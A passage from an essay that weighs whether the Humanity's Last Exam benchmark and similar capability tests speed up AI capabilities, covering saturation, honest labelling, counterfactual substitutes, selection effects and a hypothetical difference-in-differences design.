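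The example probably exaggerates the effect of a public exam. Large companies already have private tests, so the exam's effect depends on what it adds to those tests. A very hard exam is also a poor measure of small improvements while models still get over 90% of it wrong. It becomes more useful to developers as scores approach the middle of the range, as they had by 2026.

The same argument defends capability benchmarks better than their makers usually do. Anyone applying the rule has to find out whether a safety method raises general capabilities, and a saturated test makes this difficult. If a model already scores 93% on MMLU, a new method can add at most seven points, and some of the remaining questions may have wrong answers in the key. A method with a substantial capabilities externality might then look harmless. The 2024 study used MMLU and MATH to calculate its capabilities scores,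 so CAIS could not have carried it out without tests of this kind. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the exam paper published in *Nature*, gives saturation as the reason for building the exam and points out that models score over 90% on MMLU.

This is a good reason for somebody to make harder capability tests, but a weaker reason to offer prizes for questions and publish them, since safety researchers could measure side effects with a test shared only among themselves and independent evaluators.

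### Honest labelling and substitute benchmarks

CAIS can fairly say it has not presented the exam as safety work. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #46* introduced the exam as a benchmark "for testing AI capabilities", and the title of the *Nature* paper gives the same purpose. A company that cites a high score as evidence of a more capable model is not safetywashing.

Honest labelling answers the accusation of safetywashing but not the one about externalities, because a correctly labelled benchmark can still advance general capabilities. The labelling does help readers judge the project, and it distinguishes the exam from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA, which developers could present as evidence of safety.

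CAIS could reasonably call one part of the exam safety research. Phan and colleagues also asked models how confident they were and reported their RMS calibration error, which the 2024 study had found to be largely separate from accuracy. Models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. A developer who reduced this overconfidence without making the model more knowledgeable would make differential safety progress, but companies unfortunately advertise accuracy scores instead.

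A defender could also argue, much as Christiano did about his work on RLHF, that others would have built a similar exam if CAIS had not. This is quite likely, because every developer could see that the old tests had become too easy, and other groups were already writing harder ones. If another group would have released an equally good exam six months later, CAIS is responsible for at most six months of whatever acceleration the exam causes.

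But the same six months also limit the benefits, because policymakers and forecasters would have waited only that long for another reference point. The argument therefore makes the project's good and bad effects less important without improving the balance between them. CAIS would have to show that its exam is better for safety than the likely substitute, perhaps because of the calibration results or because a nonprofit is more trustworthy than a company that sells models.

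Building capability benchmarks also fits poorly with Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice to leave crowded work to others. One forum commenter applied the same idea to benchmarks, arguing that since somebody would make them anyway, safety researchers should let a capability researcher do it and spend their time on something more useful. That seems right for an academic exam but is less persuasive for the Remote Labor Index, because companies that sell AI agents have little reason to publish a test that their products nearly always fail.

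### Why rising scores don't show what the exam caused

OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the full exam in early 2025, and by September 2026 a model had scored 61.4% on the text-only questions. The two scores cover different sets of questions, so the exact difference means little, but models have clearly become much better at this kind of test. The rise does not by itself show that the exam drove the improvement.

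The timing suggests that most of the causes of the rise in scores predated the exam. OpenAI had already built o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and Scale AI noted in its announcement that reasoning had improved significantly over earlier models. Developers had strong commercial reasons to extend that approach with or without a new exam. Phan and colleagues also predicted the rapid rise when they released the exam, because models had quickly mastered earlier benchmarks. If the previous trend was enough to predict the rise, the rise alone is little evidence that the exam contributed to it.

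Some of the early rise in scores may not reflect better models. The organisers selected questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, so those models were bound to score badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an organiser starts with 1,000 questions and removes the 300 that the old model can answer. The old model then scores 0% on the remaining 700. A new model of equal ability also knows the answers to 300 of the original questions, but only 200 of them are among those removed. It answers the other 100 correctly and scores 14%. The real effect was probably smaller because the organisers used several models, and it can't explain scores above 60%. Still, the first few points are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. Yue herself warned that the few correct answers in the final round of testing could be due to chance.

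There is better evidence that companies compete on these benchmarks. When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it advertised that the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to beat human experts on the test. Google got that score by having the model reason through each question 32 times and combining the answers. With the simpler procedure that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%. Google clearly cared enough about MMLU to look for a flattering way to report its score. But companies can put some of their competitive effort into presentation, and having a model answer the same questions in a more elaborate way is a much smaller change than making the model more capable.

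Humanity's Last Exam soon had a similar role, and xAI promoted Grok 4 Heavy by citing the model's score of just over 50%. The Cognitive Revolution's host had introduced Hendrycks as an adviser to xAI. That connection is another good reason for someone outside CAIS to estimate the exam's effects, though it does not show that the exam helped xAI build a better model.

To find out what a benchmark caused, a researcher would have to compare progress with and without one. An independent group could write private test questions in two similar subjects and then publish a benchmark in only one of them, chosen at random. Here is how the results might look, in points gained on the private questions:

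| Subject | Gain in the year before publication | Gain in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, with a public benchmark | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Biology, without one | 6 | 11 | +5 |

The best estimate of the benchmark's effect is 3 points. Progress accelerated by 8 points in chemistry, which had the benchmark, and by 5 points in biology, which had none, and the estimate is the difference between the two. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Crediting the benchmark with the full 8 points, or with all 14 points of progress in chemistry, would ignore the acceleration in biology.

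Even those 3 points may not be a gain in general capabilities. Suppose that both subjects would have gained 12.5 points if nobody had published anything, and that the benchmark led some researchers to switch from biology to chemistry. Chemistry would then gain 14 points and biology 11, as in the table, but the total would be 25 either way. The benchmark would have redirected capability research without speeding it up. The rule is about general capabilities, so a researcher would also need to track abilities that neither subject covers.

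CAIS and Scale AI had enough material to try something like this. With 13,000 questions at the review stage, they could have published the exam in half of the subjects and kept the other half private for a year. They did hold back a subset of questions, but it only helps detect whether a model has learned the public answers. If a model scores 60% on the public questions and 50% on equally hard private ones, it has probably learned some of them. A model that scores 60% on both has genuine ability, but developers might still have worked on that ability because of the exam.

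MATH contributed training material to at least one leading model, and companies compete for high scores on MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam. These benchmarks probably sped up capability research somewhat, but nobody has yet shown that their effect was large compared with that of more computing power, more data and the prospect of enormous revenue.

### Which version of the rule the exam breaks

CAIS's current policy for its own research is the easiest version of the rule for the exam to satisfy. The policy rules out pursuing safety by making models more capable. The exam is supposed to improve safety by informing people, which does not require any model to become more capable, so on a literal reading CAIS is following its policy.

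It is unclear whether the benchmarks pass the balance version of the rule. A small acceleration in capabilities could be acceptable in exchange for much better public understanding of AI, but nobody has estimated either quantity well enough to compare them. The Remote Labor Index probably has a better balance than the exam, because its results bear more directly on jobs and it is harder to turn into a simple training exercise.

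The exam is hard to reconcile with the strict version of the rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika limited that version to safety research, so CAIS could reply that it doesn't cover an openly labelled capability test. But an organisation could then escape the rule by calling a project capability research, even though the reasons for the rule would still apply. The case for the exam also depends on its makers weighing its drawbacks against its benefits. Hendrycks advised safety researchers not to do this for their own projects, so a safety team that took his advice literally would have left the exam to someone else.

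CAIS could have avoided some of this criticism by reporting the exam's capabilities externalities, as the 2022 paper requires of safety research. Phan and colleagues explain how the exam might help policymakers but do not estimate how much it might help developers. Hendrycks and Mazeika did fill in an x-risk sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a far less influential benchmark.
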